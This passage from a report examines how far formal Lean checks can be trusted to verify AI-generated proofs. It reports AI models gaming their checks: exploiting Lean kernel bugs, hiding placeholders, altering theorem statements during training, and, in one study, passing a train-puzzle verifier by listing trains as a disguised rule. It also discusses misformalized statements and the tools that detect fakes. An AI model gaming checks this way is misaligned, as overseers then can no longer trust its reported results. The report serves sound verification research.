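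De Moura concludes that checking proofs with an independent kernel still works, because the exploit needed two different bugs, but that users need current versions of both programs. This protects less well against a deliberate search than against accidents, because someone who knows both bugs can design a proof that passes both programs every time.

Checkers can also share a bug. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a checker written in Lean itself, so that people can prove theorems about the checker's correctness. So far the proofs cover only parts of it. The checker can check Lean's entire mathematical library and takes 20–50% longer than the official kernel. But its treatment of data types was copied from the official kernel and had the same bug. With a different bug, described in Lean's later release notes, the checker nanoda accepted the bogus proof, while the developers believe Lean4Lean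 would have rejected it.

More such bugs seem likely. Six days before the Collatz fix, the developers fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026. Openwall (2026), a security site, quotes de Moura as saying "This is going to keep happening" because AI systems are so good at exploiting kernel bugs.

Ordinary training would seldom have a kernel exploit to reinforce, because a model is much less likely to stumble on a malformed data type that has to bypass the front end than to leave a search command in a proof by accident. A stronger model that looks for bugs could find kernel exploits more often. Meituan's stricter check rejects submissions that contain several kinds of metaprogram, and rejecting those that contain any kind would block this way of bypassing the front end.

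### Checks designed for dishonest proofs

Lean's developers recommend the tool Comparator for proofs that may be dishonest. According to its description on Reservoir, Lean's package index, whoever wants the proof supplies a trusted file with the theorem and a list of permitted axioms. Comparator checks that the submission proves the same theorem and uses only those axioms. It can also run the nanoda kernel in addition to the official one. The submitted proof reaches the kernel as data, so that a metaprogram in the file can't tamper with the check.

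Comparator would have caught the redefined "divides" in the Putnam example, because it takes the meaning of the theorem from the trusted file. It would also have rejected DeepSeek's hidden placeholders. But it didn't protect against the Collatz exploit, according to Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026. According to Lean's notes on a later version, it also didn't protect against some other kernel bugs unless the user ran an external checker such as nanoda as well.

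A similar tool, SafeVerify, compares a submission with a trusted version of the theorem. According to Reservoir, the PutnamBench leaderboard, which ranks provers on Putnam problems, has used it for some entries. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends the strictest available checks for training rewards as well, so that a model never gets credit for a proof that a later audit would reject.

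Strict checks reject some correct proofs. Lean has a command that settles a calculation by compiling and running it, which is convenient but requires trusting the compiler as well as the kernel. An outline in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* uses this command to show that the least common multiple of 8 and 3 is 24. The result is correct, but Comparator doesn't allow the command, so a finished proof containing this step would fail. The model could learn to do the calculation another way, so rejecting such proofs seems a small problem compared with rewarding fake ones.

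### Why a checker's flaws are easier to fix

When someone finds a flaw in a formal checker, the developers can fix the code and rerun every stored proof to see exactly which ones depended on the flaw. Bodla and Yang needed only one extra command per proof to do this for the hidden placeholder.

The developers can also turn each exploit into a permanent test. Lean's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* comes from an old bug in nanoda. The test gives the natural numbers a wrong rule for recursion, and a correct checker has to reject the result. Anyone who writes a new checker can run it against the whole collection of tests. According to Lean's *Checker "kiota"*, a recent checker written from scratch gave 272 correct verdicts, no wrong ones, and no verdict on another five tests.

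Developers can't fix a model grader as reliably as a formal checker. If a model grader accepts a false lemma about compactness, they can train it to reject the examples they know about, but it may still accept the same mistake when it is worded differently or appears in another field. They also can't rerun the retrained grader on old proofs to find out which ones relied on the weakness, because the new grader has unknown weaknesses too. A formal checker enforces a precise definition of correctness, so each bug is a departure from a known standard, even if nobody knows how many bugs remain.

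Fixing the checker doesn't fix a model that has already learned to exploit it. Meituan could return to an earlier checkpoint because a sudden rise in passes had shown roughly when the exploiting began. An exploit that works on only a few problems, like DeepSeek's, causes no such rise. Developers then have to audit the proofs during training, or the model will keep trying the exploit until somebody else finds it.

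### A bet on expert scrutiny

In September 2026, two people who work on formal verification bet $256 on whether a flawed Lean proof would hold up under expert scrutiny. The one betting that it would has about eight years' experience with formal methods but isn't a Lean specialist, while the one betting that it wouldn't is a specialist who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms.

For the bet to resolve as yes, someone must publish an AI-generated Lean proof within a year, and it must pass Comparator. At least two experienced Lean programmers must examine and discuss it on the community's chat server. It must then take at least 48 hours for anyone to discover that the proof is wrong, either because it exploits a flaw in Lean or because the formal statement is subtly different from the intended theorem.

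The formal-methods researcher expects this to happen because developers have strong commercial reasons to train models on Lean, and reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat. He also cites computer security, where attackers have found routes that nobody had thought to defend, including ones that exploit the physics of memory chips. He thinks that as models get better, some of their cheats will get past a quick expert review. He adds that it is unclear whether OpenAI found all the Lean bugs it has reported by looking for them, or came across some when its models cheated in training.

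The Lean specialist agrees that more kernel bugs will turn up and that models will exploit them, but he doubts that the exploits can stay hidden for long from people who know the system. Users can inspect a Lean proof at every stage, from source code to proof term, and a fake that passes one check tends to look wrong in another. For instance, writing the malformed data type from the Collatz file back out as ordinary source code immediately produces an error. Tampering with Lean also requires unusual commands that a text search can find. He worries most that a small exploit could hide in millions of lines of generated code.

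The Collatz file partly supports his side. Gopinathan diagnosed it three days after it was published, but people who examined it could apparently tell that it was a cheat. A disproof of a famous conjecture also attracts suspicion. A fake proof of a routine lemma in a large project would get much less attention, and might never face the scrutiny that the bet requires.

The specialist concedes that his analysis barely addresses wrong formal statements. This gap is significant because a proof of the wrong statement can be entirely valid, so his inspection methods may all find nothing unusual.

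Either outcome will be limited evidence about training. A person could build a winning fake on purpose, as Kumar did, without any model having learned to cheat. If nobody finds a qualifying fake, there may have been none, or one may have been good enough to go unfound all year. The bet can reveal only flaws that last more than two days and are still found in time.

### A program enforces only what it tests

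Even a program without bugs can reward the wrong thing if it tests only part of what the developers want. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied this with logic puzzles about trains. The model sees descriptions of several trains, some heading east and some west, and has to find a rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A program then runs the rule and checks whether it gives every train the right direction.

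Some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead of looking for a rule. The list gives every train the right direction, so the program accepts it. GPT-5 sometimes disguised the list as a rule by referring to individual cars, as in "A train goes east if it has car 0_1, or car 10_1", and so on. This looks like a general rule but only picks out particular trains.

Helff and colleagues exposed this by renaming the trains and cars and running the same answer again. A real rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names fails.

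On the hardest quarter of the puzzles, GPT-5-nano found a real rule for 3% and used a shortcut on 74%. GPT-5 used only four shortcuts across all 1,000 puzzles. More computing time led GPT-5-mini to use more shortcuts, from none at its lowest reasoning setting to 32 at medium and over 80 at the highest.

Models that hadn't trained on verifiable rewards used no shortcuts, but comparing finished models is weak evidence about what causes shortcuts. OpenAI hasn't published how it trained its models, so the researchers had to guess at it. Two of the three Olmo models trained on such rewards also used no shortcuts. The third, Olmo 3.1, trained for longer than its predecessor and used 13.

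A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, changing only the reward program. One copy was rewarded on puzzles with the original names. Its scores on the original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. The original score then kept rising while the renamed score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. The other copy was rewarded on the renamed puzzles, and its two scores stayed together throughout.

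The experiment covers one type of puzzle and one fairly small model. But the original program did exactly what the researchers had written it to do, so it had no bug in the usual sense. The shortcut disappeared when they made the program test the property they cared about, that the rule should hold for trains in general.

That was possible because renaming captures this property well enough for a program to test it. No comparable program can test whether a formal statement in Lean matches what the mathematicians meant. Meituan's system has two language models vote on whether each formal statement matches the original problem. If both miss the same mismatch, the model being trained can earn full reward for a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

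## Does a verified formal proof establish the theorem that people meant?

A *misformalization* is a formal statement that differs in meaning from the intended theorem. A single missing condition is enough to cause one.

### How a missing condition changes a theorem

The Erdős–Straus conjecture, which resisted mathematicians for decades, is about writing fractions such as 4/5 as a sum of three fractions with 1 on top, such as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. Suppose a translator leaves out one condition:

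| Version | Statement |
|---|---|
| Intended | For every whole number n ≥ 2, some *positive* integers x, y and z satisfy 4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z. |
| Misformalized | For every whole number n ≥ 2, some integers x, y and z satisfy 4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z. |

The second version allows negative numbers, which makes it easy to prove. If n is even, 4/n = 1/(n/2) + 1/n + 1/n. If n is odd, take x = (n − 1)/2, y = (n + 1)/2 and z = −n(n² − 1)/4. For n = 5, this gives 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/30 = 4/5. Lean would accept this proof because it is valid. If the translator declares x, y and z as integers, positivity has to be stated as a separate condition, and Lean gives no warning if it is missing.

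Lean's default values can cause a less visible mismatch. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, imagine a textbook that defines N as the smallest natural number n for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers. If the equation is x + y = n, there is always a solution (x = n, y = 0), so N doesn't exist and claims about it are meaningless. But Lean's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so N becomes 0 and Lean accepts the claim that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1 for r = 1/(N + 1).

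Bastounis and colleagues also show that no program can decide, for every equation, whether such an N exists. The result covers equations constructed to be undecidable, so it probably matters little for ordinary theorems. A translator could also make the gap visible by adding "if N exists" as a condition.

### Faults in real formal statements

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven famous problems, and *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* is a public collection of formal versions of them. By September 2026, contributors had found serious faults in at least four of the seven:

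| Problem | Fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Hodge conjecture | Under the definitions, none of the geometric objects in question had any points | The conjecture was true because there was nothing to check |
| P versus NP | A bad encoding put every decision problem in the class NP | P ≠ NP would follow easily, since no algorithm solves some problems |
| Navier–Stokes | One statement claimed that at least one of several alternative answers holds | It had a proof that used no fluid dynamics |
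| Yang–Mills | The conditions didn't tie the data to Yang–Mills theory | A two-dimensional toy model was enough for existence |

The maintainers corrected the P versus NP statement and removed the combined Navier–Stokes statement, which had reappeared a month after its first removal. They marked the other two as incomplete. The Hodge statement has a second fault, and repairing only the first would change the statement from trivially true to false.

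The maintainers now ask that every change to a statement come with a test showing that the new version isn't trivially provable or refutable. These tests take little effort and would have caught the faults in the table, but they can't detect a statement that is only somewhat easier than the intended one.

These problems involve unusually difficult definitions, so four out of seven isn't a general error rate. Textbook mathematics should be easier to translate, but a large attempt in spring 2026 also went badly. Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. According to Bastounis and colleagues, members of the Lean community soon disputed the claim.

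For one book, Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements. Jack McCarthy looked through them and could not find one without a fatal error. In a second book, on algebraic geometry, Brian Nugent found that the successes, about 60% of the book, were exactly the results already in Lean's library. Meta's system had checked the translations for faithfulness, mainly with other AI models. If McCarthy is right, every translation those models accepted in the first book was wrong. These are forum comments on two of the 26 books, not a systematic audit.

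### The model grader returns

Developers need a large supply of formal statements to train a model to write Lean proofs, and most mathematical problems exist only in prose. They therefore have models translate the problems, and a language model often judges the translations. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* describes how Meituan prepares training data in this way:

1. A translation model writes several formal versions of a problem.
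2. Lean checks that each version compiles, and a model grader discards those whose meaning seems to have changed.
3. If no version passes, the translation model revises its best attempt until one does.
4. A proof-writing model tries to prove one of the accepted versions, then repeats this with others.

In the third step, a translator that keeps revising until the model grader accepts the translation will sometimes correct the mistake and sometimes only make it harder to see. Translation is also one of the tasks in Meituan's reinforcement learning. If the grader's verdict sets the reward there, the selection argument applies to translations as well as to prose proofs.

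The fourth step favours statements that are too easy. Suppose the grader accepts four versions of a hard problem. Three are faithful but too hard for the proof-writing model, while the other lacks a condition and has a short proof. Only the proof of the faulty version then enters the training data. Meituan tries several versions to get more varied data and a better chance of finding a proof, but this also gives the model more chances to prove a faulty version.

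Even a small share of faulty statements can matter on hard problems. If 5% of the statements are trivially true by mistake and the model can prove 1% of the others, about 84% of the statements it proves are faulty. The faulty statements that every attempt proves would do little harm, because they give the group-average algorithm nothing to reinforce. The harmful ones have a loophole that only some attempts find, because training then rewards looking for loopholes. The resulting model would still write valid proofs, but it would be good at proving something other than what people meant.

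The cheating in Meituan's own run was different, because the model itself changed the meaning of the statements. Meituan caught this with a stricter check that compared each statement with the original formal one, but that check would not detect a fault in the original. So the run isn't direct evidence that models learn to exploit faulty translations in training, although that is plausible.

### Should judges read only the statement?

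Miranda's argument for this, from June 2026, has four steps:

1. Judges are needed for prose proofs only because people can't check long arguments line by line, and a formal proof removes that need.
2. The hard part of formalization is translating the theorem faithfully. Given the right statement, finding a formal proof is more tractable.
3. Lean's kernel then checks the proof, and its verdict doesn't depend on how any model was trained.
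4. A judge therefore has one task left, which is to decide whether the formal statement is the intended one.

On this view, benchmarks of proof grading like *QEDBENCH* measure a skill that will soon be unnecessary.

The strongest point in Miranda's favour is that statements are short. A reader who only has to compare a few lines, and the definitions behind them, with a familiar theorem can spend far more time on each line than a reader of a long proof. Miranda overstates the reliability of the kernel, which accepted the false Collatz disproof a month later, but developers could fix that bug within hours.

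His proposal leaves models with a task they are bad at. Miranda favours a benchmark called VeriBench, which tests whether an AI agent can write a formal theorem that covers everything it should, and he says agents mostly still can't. If models are also poor judges of such theorems, as Meta's project suggests, a person has to read each statement. That is feasible for a famous conjecture, but much harder for a training set with tens of thousands of translated problems.

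The main objection to formalizing everything used to be the work it took. In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, the mathematician Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn says that a one-page textbook proof takes several days or weeks to formalize, even if all the concepts it needs are already in the computer. Formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. But The Indian Express reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's Claude formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of code.

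This makes the objection much weaker for important results. It still matters in training, where a grader has to score many thousands of attempts quickly. Developers can avoid translating proofs by training a model to write Lean from the start, but the model then gets no reward for explaining anything in prose.

**Missing definitions** are a harder problem. A faithful version of the Hodge conjecture needs several concepts that Lean's library lacks, and the maintainers of the Millennium collection describe adding them as a substantial project. Outside pure mathematics, there may be nothing to formalize yet. Douglas (2026), in *Axioms for physical reasoning*, writes that physicists accept most results in theoretical physics without a rigorous proof, and that many of these results have no such proof within reach. Prose arguments in these areas will need human or model graders for some time.

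**Readable explanations** matter because mathematicians want to reuse the ideas in a proof as well as know that the theorem is true. Bastounis and colleagues point out that much of the interest in the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, comes from the hope that the methods used to prove it would help solve other problems. People will therefore keep reading prose proofs, and a formal proof of the same theorem doesn't guarantee that the prose proof is correct.

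Bastounis and colleagues give an example using the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The claim is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked the model to write that proof in Lean. The model returned a correct Lean proof with the right factors. Somebody who saw only that the Lean proof compiled would have concluded that the original argument was sound.

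The same thing could happen in training. Suppose developers reward a prose proof whenever a second model can turn it into Lean code that compiles. If the second model fixes errors as it translates, the flawed prose still gets the reward. This grader would almost never accept a false theorem, but it could accept many wrong proofs of true theorems. To avoid this, the developers would have to check that the Lean proof follows the prose step by step, which again requires a person or a model grader.

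### Tao's two warnings

Terence Tao had already described the main risks in February 2026, just before the First Proof organisers released their solutions. He wrote that a Lean proof can give extremely high confidence in a result when people use Lean correctly. But a proof that an AI wrote in Lean without supervision from a Lean expert could still be unsatisfactory or even worthless, for two reasons.

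A formal proof may add axioms beyond the three standard ones or use malicious metaprogramming. The formal statement may also contain a subtle error that allows it to be proved on a technicality. Tao considers such errors a particular risk when an AI wrote both the statement and the proof.

Tools like Comparator now deal with much of the first problem. No such tool exists for the second problem unless there is already a trusted formal statement. This is largely why some recent AI results are better supported than others.

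### What stands behind the newest results

| Result | What programs and people checked | What a reader must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | Lean checked the final theorem, and outside mathematicians compared parts of the code with the paper | The formal statement, and any step where the paper and the code differ |
| 719 manuscripts (OpenAI) | Lean checked 300 of the main results | The formal statements of those 300, and the prose proofs of the other 419 |
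| Yang–Mills (OpenAI) | Lean checked the formal proof, and five physicists compared it with the problem | The physicists' judgment of what counts as a solution, and the prose |
| Riemann Hypothesis (Anthropic mathematician with Claude) | Several checkers verified the proof, and two tools compared the statement with an existing one | The library's definitions, and the checkers |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the prize problem asks whether smooth solutions can break down. In September 2026, OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof showing that they can, for a version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the published result is narrower than the one first announced and that OpenAI won't claim the prize.

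Bastounis and colleagues found that the paper and the Lean code don't match. One mismatch concerns an equation that involves a function F of two variables. To control the first m derivatives of the equation's solution, the paper uses the first m + 4 derivatives of F, but the closest theorem in the code needs m + 5. Because that theorem assumes more, it is weaker than the result the paper claims.

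The paper's stronger bound still looks right. F is a sum of waves, and each extra derivative of F that we control shrinks the bound on the wave of frequency k by a factor of about |k|. The paper has four spare derivatives and loses one in solving the equation, which leaves terms of size about 1/|k|³. In two dimensions, about |k| frequencies lie at distance roughly |k| from the origin, so the sum of these terms is finite. This short calculation supports the lemma, but the Lean code doesn't verify it.

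The other mismatch, in a bound on the effect of pressure, is larger. The code proves a different inequality from the paper's, by a different method, and the code's bound depends on an extra quantity, the size of the velocity's gradient. The paper's bound doesn't follow from the code's.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's prose proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Nothing suggests that training against a grader caused the mismatch. Whatever its training, a model that revises its translation until Lean accepts it could depart from the original argument, because Lean doesn't check that the two match.

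Mathematicians can therefore rely on the main theorem if its formal statement is right, but they should check any lemma from the paper that they want to use.

According to The Indian Express, 300 of the 719 manuscripts left in OpenAI's October release have a formal proof of their main result. Such a proof doesn't verify every intermediate claim in the manuscript, as the Navier–Stokes case shows. Readers also need to know who wrote and checked each formal statement, since Tao's second warning applies to all of them.

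Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The prize problem has two parts: showing that the theory exists in a rigorous sense, and showing that it has a *mass gap*, meaning that it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of the first part. In *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, quotes the company as saying that it had the prose proof on 9 September and finished the formalization on 16 October.

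OpenAI at first withheld the 1,147-page prose proof and gave it to a committee of five physicists. On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied and published the formal proof, about a million lines of Lean. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that the committee checked whether the Lean code corresponded to the problem. The committee wrote that it did "not claim to fully understand" the prose proof. It published the prose proof about a month after the announcement, following criticism from mathematicians, including a group that advises OpenAI on its releases.

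Lean had checked the logic and physicists had checked the statement, much as Miranda recommends, but Woit disputes whether the result is what the prize problem asks for. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he argues that OpenAI proved only "weak existence". Roughly, this means showing that some sequence of approximations has a limit, without showing that the limit has the required properties. Under the official problem text, such a proof does not qualify unless it also establishes properties such as the mass gap.

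Arthur Jaffe, who sits on the committee, wrote the official text with Edward Witten. Witten called the proof a "very important milestone", but that doesn't settle whether it solves the first part of the problem. More Lean code wouldn't either, because the dispute is about which formal statement the problem requires.

OpenAI also claimed existence proofs for quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force, and for a unified theory of particle physics. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, another post by Woit, describes the committee's assessments of these claims as highly incomplete.

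Within hours of the Lean code's release, other groups had AI agents write prose explanations of it. These may help readers, but they are translations too, and Bastounis and colleagues point out that somebody still has to check that such an explanation matches the formal proof.

The Riemann Hypothesis says that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function (the inputs at which its value is 0) all have real part 1/2, except for the negative even integers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with Claude. He published about 17 million lines of Lean but no prose proof.

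Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* noted that Lean couldn't confirm that the formal theorem in the announced proof was the Riemann Hypothesis. The question of whether they matched had an unusually good answer, because people had written a formal statement of the hypothesis before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe adding that statement to Mathlib, Lean's main library. Their project also proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which is some evidence that their definitions are sound, since badly wrong definitions tend to cause problems in proofs of known theorems.

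According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement. The day after the announcement, the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative certified the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the two organizations used Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. They ran the checks on an export that contained no executable code, which rules out a metaprogram like the one in the false Collatz disproof.

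This is much stronger support than the other results have, because neither Claude nor Anthropic wrote the statement that Claude had to prove. But the certificate covers only the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims the generalized version, which concerns a larger family of functions. Readers need separate evidence that the formal statement and proof of that version are right.

There was no prose proof, so nobody had to decide whether a persuasive argument was sound. But people can't learn much from the proof yet. Alpöge wrote that he isn't an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said that no human fully understands the proof.
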